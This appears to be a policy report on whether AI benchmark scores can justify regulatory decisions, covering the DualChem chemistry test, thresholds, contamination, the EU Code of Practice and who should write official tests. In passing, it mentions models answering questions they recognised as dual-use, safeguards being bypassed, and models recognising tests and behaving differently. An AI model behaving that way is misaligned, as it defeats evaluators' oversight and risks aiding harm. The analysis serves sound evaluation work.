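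When a benchmark doesn't clearly define what it measures, its annotators have to supply their own definitions. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only loosely, so the crowdworkers who helped make them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts as one. Their decisions became part of the tests. A written definition would let people who can't read code see the disagreement over what counts as a stereotype and join in.

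Wallach and colleagues propose examining the instruments, once they exist, through seven "lenses". These include the kinds of evidence above, whether the test looks reasonable at first sight, whether it confirms what researchers already know about the concept, and how the measurement affects people. Evaluators have to repeat this examination whenever they use a test in a new setting.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start with a claim that somebody wants to make. They ask whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, which they call a criterion, or an abstract construct. They then ask how far it goes beyond what the test measured, because a claim that goes further needs more evidence.

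*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, uses GPQA as its main example and examines three claims that people make from a high score. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65 percent of the time. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. Showing that it can answer specialised scientific questions in general would also require testing it in other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and on questions without answer options. A high score gives little support to the claim that the model has graduate-level reasoning ability.

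The two frameworks share most of their vocabulary, and Salaudeen and colleagues present theirs as building on Wallach and colleagues', but they differ over what to do with an imperfect test. Salaudeen and colleagues worry that people who judge a test only against its intended construct will throw away results that could support a more modest claim. In their framework, the evidence that matters most also depends on the claim. If an official only wants to know how a model does on questions like GPQA's, construct validity follows automatically, and the official can concentrate on whether the questions cover the field and whether the result holds in other settings. For broad claims, they want more theory than Wallach and colleagues require: a map of how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl called this a nomological network, and nobody has a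 satisfactory one for AI.

A body that commissions new tests, as the AI Office is doing, can follow Wallach and colleagues and debate the definition before anyone writes a question. The approach of Salaudeen and colleagues is more helpful for choosing among existing tests, as IMDA did at first. With that approach, though, an official may keep narrowing a claim until it is true but no longer useful. For example, a well-supported claim about multiple-choice questions gives little help to a ministry worried about weapons.

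### DualChem: from 600 answers to "uplift"

DualChem shows how much evidence can be needed to support a short official-sounding phrase. The data company Scale AI published this chemistry benchmark in October 2026 under a research agreement signed in February 2025 with the American testing centre now called CAISSI. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, explains in *Introducing DualChem* (2026) that experts from CAISSI and elsewhere in government advised on the scope and question categories. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Scale keeps the data unpublished.

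The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help a graduate student with an experiment or someone who intends harm. They cover topics such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which averaged about 50 percent, and the best scored about 67 percent. It also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose scores rose from about 32 percent to about 48 percent with a language model's help. Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use but answered it anyway.

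Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift "a novice" could get from a model. An official who reads the top score of 67 percent as a measure of that uplift would have to accept each of Kane's four inferences.

The answer key has to be right. Expert review helps, but an independent check would be better, and *ChemExplain* (2026), another chemistry benchmark, shows how to do one. It reports that eight chemists answered 600 of its questions without seeing the key and got 73.3 percent right on average. On 414 questions, two or three of them disagreed with the key, but on 321 of those they chose different answers from one another. If the key had been wrong, more of them would probably have chosen the same alternative.

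The official also needs to know how DualChem scores refusals. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a model with strict safeguards will score low even if it has the knowledge being tested, and its score will rise once somebody bypasses the safeguards. Most models answered most questions, so the effect may be small on average, but it could be large for the models that refuse most often.

A similar problem arises with Scale's finding that models' ratings of how dangerous a question was only weakly matched the experts' ratings. This counts against the models if the experts agreed with each other, but if they didn't, even a perfect model couldn't have matched them all.

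**Generalisation.** The 600 questions stand in for a much larger number that the chemists could have written. A different 600 would have produced a somewhat different score, and the usual formula estimates how different. If the items are independent, the margin for a 95 percent interval is

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.038

or about 3.8 percentage points either way. The top model's score on the larger set of questions could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 71 percent.

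The items probably aren't independent. Several may concern the same reaction or technique, and a model will tend to get all of those right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it understands the topic. Additional questions about one reaction therefore add much less information than questions about a new one. Suppose the 600 items formed 120 groups of five, and results within a group correlated at 0.5. The effective number of independent items would be 600 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5), or 200, and the margin would grow from 3.8 points to 6.5. If models always got every item in a group right or every item wrong, there would in effect be 120 items and a margin of 8.4 points.

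Picking the best of 30 scores adds a further distortion, because the winning model was probably a bit lucky with the questions. The formula also treats the items as a random draw, so the interval would be no wider if the chemists had overlooked a whole area of the subject.

**Extrapolation.** Most of the difficulty lies here, because uplift is the difference in performance between people with a model and people without one, but 67 percent is a model's score on its own. Scale did test people, and the gain of about 16 points is much better evidence of uplift than any model's score. However, the participants had chemistry degrees, so they weren't novices. True novices might gain more from the model because they have more to learn, or less because they wouldn't know what to ask or how to spot a bad answer.

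Evidence from biology is mixed. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The novices with models were about four times as accurate on tasks done at a computer. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a model's score can exaggerate how much it helps a user.

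*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted practical virology tasks in a laboratory. The models of the time did well on biology benchmarks, but only 5.2 percent of the people with access to a model completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. That is about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

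The result is also out of date. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models gave better advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). This is worrying for anyone who was reassured by the trial, and it means that the relationship between benchmark scores and uplift may change from one generation of models to the next, so evaluators would have to keep measuring it.

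At least one developer already warns that higher accuracy on WMDP-Chem, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous chemical knowledge, does not by itself demonstrate the ability to help with chemical weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes this warning with its results, in which the models compared scored between 58.6 and 78.2 percent. The warning is correct, although the developer had a commercial reason to add it.

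To treat DualChem scores as a measure of uplift to novices, an official would want a trial with people who have no training in chemistry, a comparison group with internet access, and harmless practical tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The trial should include several models with different scores, because testing only one could show that it helps people but not that models with higher DualChem scores help more.

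**Decision.** Even with a perfect measure of uplift, the official would still have to decide what to do about it. As with the readiness test, someone has to show that the action works, for instance that delaying a model's release reduces the danger enough to outweigh the harm to chemists. Someone also has to decide where to set a threshold. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that such decisions belong to the government.

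Without new trials, DualChem supports the more modest claim that the best models correctly answer around two-thirds of a set of expert-written dual-use chemistry questions, and that chemistry graduates do noticeably better on such questions with a model's help. An agency could reasonably respond by examining the top-scoring models more closely, but it shouldn't announce that a model that scores 67 percent gives novices more uplift than one that scores 60 percent.

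### Whether a flawed test beats no test

Officials may reply that they have to decide now, and that a flawed test is better than guessing. Wallach and colleagues respond to a similar objection to their position, that current evaluations are flawed but kind of work and everyone uses them. They answer that "kind of" stops being good enough as AI systems spread into real use.

Cronbach and Meehl offer the officials a better argument. People first judged temperature by touch, which is a poor instrument. The first thermometers were accepted because they roughly agreed with touch, then proved far more consistent, and eventually physicists could explain why mercury expands with heat. If people had insisted on a valid measure of temperature before using any, they would never have got one. Intelligence tests have a similar history, since psychologists originally kept the ones that agreed with teachers'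 opinions of their pupils.

But in both cases people kept comparing the instrument with something outside it, which is how the crude thermometer was improved. An agency that adopts a benchmark and never runs an uplift study has a similarly crude instrument but isn't making the comparison that could improve it.

Whether the flawed test helps in the meantime depends on what the agency would do without it and which mistakes it can tolerate. Suppose an agency can pay for three uplift trials a year and has 30 models to choose from. Picking the three with the highest DualChem scores is probably better than picking at random, even if the scores are only loosely related to uplift. A mistake means the agency uses a trial on a harmless model or tests a dangerous one a year late. That may be serious, but it is no worse than what random selection would have produced.

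Now suppose the agency uses a low score to declare a model safe and cancels a trial that it would otherwise have run. To justify this, the agency needs to know that low-scoring models hardly ever help novices, and it should not clear a model that scored low because it refused to answer. The flawed test can leave the agency worse off than having no test, because without a score it would have known that the model's safety was uncertain.

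## Whether a score justifies an official decision

Even if a test does measure how much a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, a regulator still has to choose the score at which to act. The regulator also has to ask whether chemistry is the main danger, whether last year's result still holds, and whether people will use the model in roughly the way the testers did. This is the last step in Kane's chain, from a level of ability to an action, and official guidance offers little help with it. The international network of testing bodies, NAAIMES (2026), leaves the interpretation of results out of its best-practice document.

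### Where to draw the line

Suppose a regulator tests 100 models. Ten are hazardous, meaning that they would give real help to someone planning an attack, and 90 are harmless. The test classifies 90 percent of each group correctly, so it flags nine of the hazardous models and misses one. It also flags nine of the harmless models. Half of the 18 flagged models are therefore harmless.

The false alarms are so common because most of the models are harmless. If only one model in 100 were hazardous, the same test would flag about 11, and about ten of those would be harmless. If half the models were hazardous, it would flag 50 in 100, and only five of those would be harmless. Regulators rarely know what share of models are hazardous, so they can't work out from a test's accuracy how far to trust a flag.

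They can choose the threshold, though. Suppose harmless models score 40 on average and hazardous ones 66, and that scores in each group spread out in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 53, halfway between the averages, produces the figures above. Other thresholds give different results, rounded here to whole models:

| Threshold | Hazardous models flagged (of 10) | Harmless models flagged (of 90) | Hazardous models that pass |
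|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 28 | 0 |
| 53 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 60 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 53 catches two more hazardous models and causes seven more false alarms. Lowering it again to 45 catches the last hazardous model and causes another 19 false alarms. A regulator who thinks one miss is as bad as ten false alarms should choose 53. One who thinks a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms should choose 45, and one who thinks it is as bad as two should choose 60.

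Whoever sets the threshold decides how many false alarms to accept for each dangerous model caught, even if they never write that number down. The threshold should depend on what happens to a flagged model. Under the American executive order, a flag leads to a request for early access that the developer can decline, so a false alarm does little harm and a low threshold makes sense. A threshold for taking models off the market should probably be higher.

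In the European Union, developers set many of these thresholds themselves. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers who sign it to define "risk tiers" for systemic risks, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). They must also leave a safety margin for errors in testing and for later improvements to the model, such as using 45 instead of 53 in the example. But a false alarm about a model mostly hurts its developer, while a miss mostly hurts other people, so the developer has a reason to keep the margin small.

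A model's score also depends partly on luck. The top score on DualChem had a margin of error of at least 3.8 points either way. With that margin, a model that scores 55 could belong on either side of a threshold of 53. NIST has published a statistical method that estimates how difficult each item is and predicts how a model would do on similar items outside the test. NIST tested the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST lists buyers of AI systems among those who could use the results.

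### Which dangers the tests cover

An accurate chemistry test with a sensible threshold doesn't measure the risk of cyberattacks. Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), doesn't define the state-of-the-art protocols it requires, but the Code of Practice requires every signatory to examine four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

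For each risk, the developer must run evaluations that suit the model, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The evaluations must be accurate in the test setting, a reasonable guide to behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The testers need relevant expertise and enough time, which for most methods means at least 20 working days. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer has searched for qualified ones and found none. The AI Office then receives the results, a description of the methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying law dates from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

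The Code also lets developers skip some of this work based partly on benchmark scores. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than an already assessed model on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and if the developer knows of no other reason to think it riskier. Outside evaluators then don't have to test it for that risk. This sensibly saves effort on minor updates, but a hazardous model could also escape outside testing if the benchmarks miss a dangerous ability.

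In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in well-known public benchmarks. They listed the benchmarks mentioned in the technical documents of five large developers and excluded those on coding and mathematics. They kept five, including MMLU and the bias test BBQ, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

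That is too many to label by hand, so the team used a language model as a judge. Human experts first labelled 597 sample questions by which of the Code's capabilities and tendencies each one tests. Three models then labelled the same sample. After correcting for chance agreement, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the team used it to label the whole collection.

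| Capability or tendency listed in the Code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Hallucinating | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Loss of control had the least coverage of the four risks. Prandi and colleagues assigned it 844 questions, or 0.4 percent of the total. Of these, 813 are labeled "misalignment", but they are mostly questions from MMLU's philosophy exams that test knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer them correctly and still ignore an instruction to stop.

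The three zeros are believable, because exam questions rarely ask a model to copy itself. But the judge's good agreement with the experts does little to support them. If only 17 questions in 194,955 concern CBRN weapons, a sample of 597 will probably contain none, so the agreement scores mostly reflect common labels such as hallucination.

The link from labels to risks can also be disputed. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities contribute to which risk, so the team made its own choices and counted both hallucination and bias as contributing to harmful manipulation. That gave manipulation a coverage of 88.2 percent, although only 642 questions concern manipulating, persuading or deceiving anyone. The total also counts a question twice if it has two of the relevant labels. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where the judge treated a wrong answer to a factual question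 as a hallucination, much as Singapore's cookbook does.

The choice of benchmarks probably affects the results most. The team's own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic report results on SecureBio's tests, but those tests are not among the six benchmarks. The figure of 17 therefore describes mostly general-purpose benchmarks and omits the specialised ones that developers use for biology. The team also counted 115,700 questions in MMLU, while Singapore's copy has 17,487, so many of the labelled questions may not belong to the test developers report scores on. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations. Still, if a developer sent the AI Office only its scores on these six benchmarks, the office would learn almost nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

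Developers now have more relevant public tests to choose from. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks, including loss of control, and ran 1,188 items on 18 models. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated work setting, with documents and an earlier conversation. Models' safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower when calculated from the worst response to each item than from the average over all its versions.

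Part of that drop is inevitable, since the lowest of several results can't exceed their average. A human checker judged that only 83 percent of a sample preserved the original harm, so some versions may also have changed the question. But a regulator who requires a safety score of 60 still has to specify which of the two scores must meet that threshold. The published scores may also mislead people who don't read the caveats. Of 21 people who tried the project's online dashboard, 20 felt they understood what a score represents, but only ten felt they understood what it does not represent.

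### How a good test goes bad

A test can also become less accurate after a government adopts it. One cause is contamination, in which test items get into a model's training data. If contamination added ten points to every score in the example of 100 models, a threshold of 53 would flag all ten hazardous models and 34 harmless ones. On a test of safe behaviour, where a high score is reassuring, the same inflation would let hazardous models pass. For this reason, Emmerson and colleagues exclude public items in their original wording from their scores.

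OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives contamination as one reason the company stopped using this standard coding benchmark in February 2026. The items are real bugs from public software projects, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix for at least some of them. OpenAI also audited 27.6 percent of the items, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. An excellent programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore score no more than about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. If a government had set a threshold of 90 percent for dangerous coding ability, a model might have needed to memorise answers to reach it.

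The slow progress on that benchmark, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, could easily have passed for ordinary saturation. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model both problems with a formula for how well a single item distinguishes between leading models:

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the leading models. The function φ is largest when θ equals c and shrinks as they move apart, because an item that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't distinguish between the models. The last term, z, measures from 0 to 1 how far the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. As models improve, the easy items stop contributing and only the hard ones still distinguish between models. If every leading chatbot answers the same 180 of the pharmacists' 200 questions correctly, all of them reach the health ministry's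 90 percent threshold, and any ranking depends on the other 20.

Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing saturated tests gets more expensive, because fewer and fewer experts can write a question that the best models fail. They also argue that private test-makers will spend too little on replacements, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Their argument is largely theoretical, and their evidence on what experts earn comes from micro1, a platform for such work. Saturation also matters less for some decisions than for others. A regulator can't use a saturated test to rank the best models, but a low score on it may still be informative about a weaker model.

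Developers can also train a model to do well on a test without seeing its questions. A company could write thousands of prescription questions, each with four possible warnings, and train its chatbot on them. The chatbot would probably improve more on the ministry's benchmark than in conversation with patients. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission reviewed about 110 studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and listed this kind of gaming among the recurring problems. Outsiders have trouble proving it in a particular case because they seldom see the training data.

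Eriksson and colleagues also cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. The score shows what the model can do on a budget that few users have, though spending that much isn't cheating. The opposite mistake is weak elicitation, when testers put in too little effort to bring out a model's full ability. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, testers who allow one attempt have only a 20 percent chance of seeing it succeed, but a criminal who makes five independent attempts has a 67 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵).

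Weak elicitation makes hazardous models look harmless. If it took ten points off every score in the example, a threshold of 53 would miss four of the ten hazardous models. The Code therefore requires developers to put at least as much effort into elicitation as the relevant criminals could, for example by giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers have reported against this requirement. It records CBRN results in which a model gets credit if any of five attempts succeeds. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

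A model may also change after its test. Under the Code, developers must update their report to the AI Office if further training, new tools or more computing power materially change what a model can do, or if new findings undermine the earlier evaluations. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

### From the benchmark to the public office

A government that wants to use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, needs to know how often they handle a whole case correctly. A benefits office may need an agent to collect documents, check them, apply the rules, calculate a payment and write a letter explaining the decision. If the agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will handle only 77 percent of cases correctly. A benchmark that tests only the calculation would miss most of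 the failures.

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for benchmarks that would suit such an office. They concluded from research on public administration that a benchmark's tasks should be meaningful, realistic, connected into a process, and drawn from public-sector work or work under similar rules. The benchmark should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly. The case for testing whole processes comes partly from past failures of automated government, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, where critics found that officials had concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it.

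The team collected more than 1,300 papers and had a language model check them against these criteria. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 1.9 percent of the papers reported a measure of fairness, 20.7 percent reported a measure of cost, and one reported both. Eight benchmarks tested connected processes from public-sector work in areas such as court administration, logistics and climate finance.

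The count of eight is uncertain. Rystrøm and colleagues compared the language model's labels with their own on a sample of papers, and the two sets agreed poorly on which benchmarks tested a process. The model applied that label to 27.3 percent of the sample, and the researchers to 8.8 percent. They argue that the model generally applied labels too readily, which would strengthen their negative result. However, it labelled only 15.2 percent of the sample as public-sector work, compared with the researchers' 23.5 percent, so it may have missed some suitable benchmarks. The main finding doesn't depend much on either label, because a benchmark has to report both cost and fairness to meet all the criteria, and the model's labels for those two measures agreed well with the researchers' labels.

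An agency doesn't need a benchmark that meets every criterion. It can find out what an agent costs by running it for a week, and a general test of office software may be quite informative about routine work. Fairness is harder to test afterwards, because the agency needs cases from different groups and has to decide what equal treatment means for the service. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest treating each missing criterion as a limit on what the score can support.

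### What a regulator could demand first

Before relying on a test, a regulator could require its authors to state the decision it is meant to inform. A statement like "measures chemical risk" is too vague to use; it would need to name the kind of model, the tools and number of attempts the model gets, the dangers the test leaves out, and what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. Anyone who later wanted to use the test for another purpose, as happened with MMLU, would have to justify the new use.

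The group that wrote the test should also estimate how many hazardous models it misses and how many harmless ones it flags at several thresholds. This is difficult because few models are known to be hazardous. Even if the regulator had ten of them and the test caught nine, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate would run from about 56 percent to nearly 100. The group may have to admit that it doesn't know the miss rate, and the regulator would then have poor grounds for letting a developer skip outside evaluation because of a low score.

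An expiry date would force someone to check whether the items have leaked, whether the best models all score near the top, and whether better elicitation has made old scores obsolete. OpenAI could drop its coding benchmark with a blog post, but a government that has written a benchmark into a regulation may need months to remove it. The regulator should plan and pay for a replacement before the expiry date, and be able to retire the test early.

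Finally, the regulator could ask an independent team to repeat the evaluation. Running the same items again would expose software faults and results that depend on one laboratory's setup. Writing new items for the same construct costs more but would also show whether a model had merely learned the old ones.

A second test can reduce either the false alarms or the missed hazards in the original example, depending on how the regulator combines the results. If two tests are each right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, acting only when both flag a model cuts the false alarms from nine to about one but misses about two hazardous models. Acting when either test flags a model catches nearly all the hazardous models but causes about 17 false alarms. Two tests by the same authors, such as those SecureBio supplies to the AI Office and the American testing centre, would probably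 share many of their mistakes, so the second would help much less.

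## Who may write the questions

Having a second team check an official test for mistakes doesn't give the first team the right to write it. Suppose a government tests chatbots for teenagers, and in one item a 16-year-old asks where to get contraception without telling her parents. Whoever writes the answer key could mark a helpful reply as either acceptable or harmful, and no experiment will show which is right. They make that choice for every family whose children use a chatbot the government has approved.

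### Three sources of legitimacy

Political scientists have spent decades on a similar problem in the European Union, where unelected officials make rules for hundreds of millions of people. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished two ways to justify such power. With input legitimacy, people have a reason to accept a decision because they, or representatives they chose, took part in it. With output legitimacy, they have a reason to accept the decision because it solves their problems.

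Vivien Schmidt added a third kind of legitimacy, throughput legitimacy, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). It depends on what happens between participation and results, such as whether officials work competently and openly, listen to the people affected and account for what they did.

The contraception item would have input legitimacy if parents and teenagers, or politicians they elected, had a say in the answer key. It would have throughput legitimacy if its authors published their reasons, disclosed who paid them and considered objections. Output legitimacy would depend on whether teenagers were better off with the approved chatbots.

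Schmidt argued that strong input can make up for weak output, and the reverse, but that a good procedure can't make up for a lack of either. A corrupt or biased procedure, though, can discredit both. If she is right, a contractor with no mandate can't gain one by keeping excellent records, but a hidden conflict of interest can discredit an otherwise sound test.

### The argument against small groups

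The case against letting a small group write official tests has four premises:

1. Whoever writes an official test and sets its threshold decides what counts as harm and how much of it to tolerate.
2. Those decisions are partly value judgements.
3. People who make value judgements that bind others need authorisation from those others and must answer to them.
4. A small contracted group has no such authorisation and answers only to its client.

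If all four are true, the group has no right to write the test on its own.

Many items are technical, which the first two premises seem to ignore. One test in a recent NIST evaluation consists of 285 hacking challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model either finds the text or doesn't, and nobody's politics affect the answer key. But somebody still chose which kinds of hacking to include and how to turn the results into a score. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, point out that even the choice of metric can hide rare cases of a disease. If one patient in 100 is ill, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is 99 percent accurate, even though it misses the one patient who is ill.

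So the objection narrows the argument but does not defeat it. Most items require only expertise to write. Value judgements are mainly in the list of dangers, the answer key for contested items, the rule for combining scores, and the threshold.

The third premise looks too demanding, because many countries let unelected central bankers set interest rates, and most people accept this as long as prices stay stable. Similarly, if a contractor's tests prevented a biological attack, few people would complain that the contractor was unelected. But central bankers usually work under a law that sets their goal, and shoppers can see roughly how well they are doing. The public can't judge an AI test this way, because if no attack happens, the test may have prevented one or nobody may have been planning one.

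People also have to agree on which results are good. Nearly everyone wants fewer biological attacks, so good results could justify a fair amount of unelected authority over weapons tests. Parents who disagree about the contraception item also disagree about what a good result would be, so pointing to results won't settle their disagreement.

A government can answer the fourth premise by extending its mandate to the contractor. Parliament passes a law empowering a ministry, and the ministry hires someone to write the questions, much as it hires engineers to design a bridge. The contractors who won the AI Office's tender are in this position, since they may propose thresholds but the office sets them.

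This works if the officials actually make the decisions. An official who receives 500 finished items, can't follow the chemistry and has a week to sign will approve value judgements she doesn't know about. The contractor could list these judgements in plain language, such as "we count a refusal as safe" or "we left out attacks on crops", and give alternatives to each. She could then choose, and explain her choice to parliament.

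A hypothetical pair of tests helps show how much authorship itself matters. Both assess chatbots for teenagers using the same 300 items, key and threshold, but a chatbot company wrote one and a commission appointed by an elected parliament wrote the other. Every chatbot gets the same score on both, so they are equally valid for the same use. Someone who cares only about results should be indifferent between them.

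Many people would still object to the company's test, for two good reasons. First, some items will be out of date next year, and the company will decide which to change. Parents who dislike the new items can complain to the company, but they can't vote it out as they can the politicians who appointed the commission. Second, outside a thought experiment, nobody knows that the two tests would have come out the same. A company has a motive to leave out questions its own chatbot fails, and readers can't see what it left out.

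A government could remove most of the first worry by taking over the right to amend the company's test, and reduce the second by paying independent experts to look for missing items. It would then matter much less who wrote the questions.

The argument is therefore a reason not to let a few virologists decide alone which dangers count, how to mark contested answers or where to put the threshold, but it is no reason to stop them from writing virology questions.

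### What small groups do well

Governments have good reasons to use small groups. A vote wouldn't have produced better questions about purification than DualChem's chemists did.

A small team can also work fast. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that the American testing centre examined DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders were indecisive. More authors would have slowed the testing, but the testing didn't cause the delay. In 2026 the American and British centres assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together and published the results in days.

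A small group is also more likely to write a coherent test. A large committee can reach agreement by giving each faction some of the questions. Suppose a refusal is scored as correct on half of a set of very similar questions and as a failure on the other half. A chatbot that refuses everything and one that answers everything would both score 50 percent, so the score would have no clear meaning.

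Finally, some questions are dangerous to publish. A ministry that wanted to ask the public whether an item about making a virus more contagious is realistic would have to publish the item and perhaps the answer. But this only justifies having a small group write the items themselves. A ministry can safely ask people whether a test should cover attacks on livestock, or how many false alarms they would accept for each hazardous model caught, because neither question reveals how to make a weapon.

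### Borrowing the authority of standards

Tests written by small groups often carry an authority that nobody formally gave them. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that this happens partly because companies and officials talk about evaluations as if they were standards.

Here, "standard" has NIST's meaning: an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised organisation usually approves. Standards get their authority partly from expertise and partly from slow procedures for reaching consensus. In other fields, experts first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI, somebody publishes an evaluation and people treat it as the standard, even though nobody has agreed on one. The American testing centre added "Standards" to its name in 2025, although evaluations were central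 to its work.

According to Abdu and Jacobs, this comparison makes evaluations look neutral, makes the people who write them look like experts on the harm, and suggests that the results hold equally well for every group of people. A company that is good at measuring language models can come to look like an authority on children, for instance. One of their examples is OpenAI, which describes its child-safety work as "creating industry-wide standards to protect children".

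Another of their examples is less convincing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was in its infancy compared with the testing of cars and aeroplanes, and asked for money for measurement research. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping industry experts at the centre. Amodei was right about the state of testing, as the later review of 445 benchmarks confirmed, although his testimony may have had the effect they describe.

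Abdu and Jacobs don't think turning evaluations into standards would solve the problem, because powerful companies have often captured standards committees too. They want governments to make sure that experts on the harm and people it affects join in deliberating about the goal before anyone writes the evaluation. For the teenage chatbot test, specialists in adolescent health and representatives of families would first define harmful advice, and engineers would then work out how to measure it.

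### Who pays the authors

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and then used o3's score on it to advertise the model in December 2024. Branford and Kraft recount that Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the benchmark, had agreed with OpenAI to keep the partnership secret until the announcement. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. This doesn't prove that the score was wrong, but readers who compared o3 with its rivals didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test.

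Governments take on such ties when they borrow tests. In late 2025 the American testing centre compared American and Chinese models on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had produced by cleaning up an academic coding test. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 63.0 percent of the tasks, the Chinese model 56.2 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4 66.7 percent. Any tilt towards OpenAI's own models was therefore too small to put GPT-5 first. But OpenAI chose the items, audited them and later stopped using the test, all without having to consult the governments that relied on it.

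Authors can have interests other than money. NIST has also used abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. Abdu and Jacobs quote the foundation as calling benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers", and it has warned that a Chinese-led benchmarking system could disadvantage American firms. An author's patriotism is unlikely to affect the answer to an abstract puzzle, but it would be a serious problem on a test of political opinions.

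In a field this small, an agency will struggle to find skilled authors with no ties to the industry. Scale AI, which wrote DualChem, sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49 percent stake in it in 2025. An agency can at least require authors to disclose their funders and clients, get written confirmation of any promise not to train models on the questions, and have someone with no interest in the results mark the contested answers.

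A government that adopts a benchmark should also ask who labelled the answers. Many benchmarks rely on hired annotators. Branford and Kraft note that these workers depend on their clients for income and follow strict instructions, so their labels tend to reflect what the client wants. An answer key that 50 annotators helped to produce may therefore express a single opinion, even though it seems less partial than one person's key.

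### One author for several governments

SecureBio writes biological tests for both the AI Office and the American testing centre. Suppose any competent team has a 20 percent chance of overlooking a particular route to a biological weapon. If the two governments hire the same team, both will miss the route 20 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) if they hire different teams whose mistakes are independent. Real teams read the same papers and often studied under the same people, so the figure for two teams would probably be between 4 and 20 percent.

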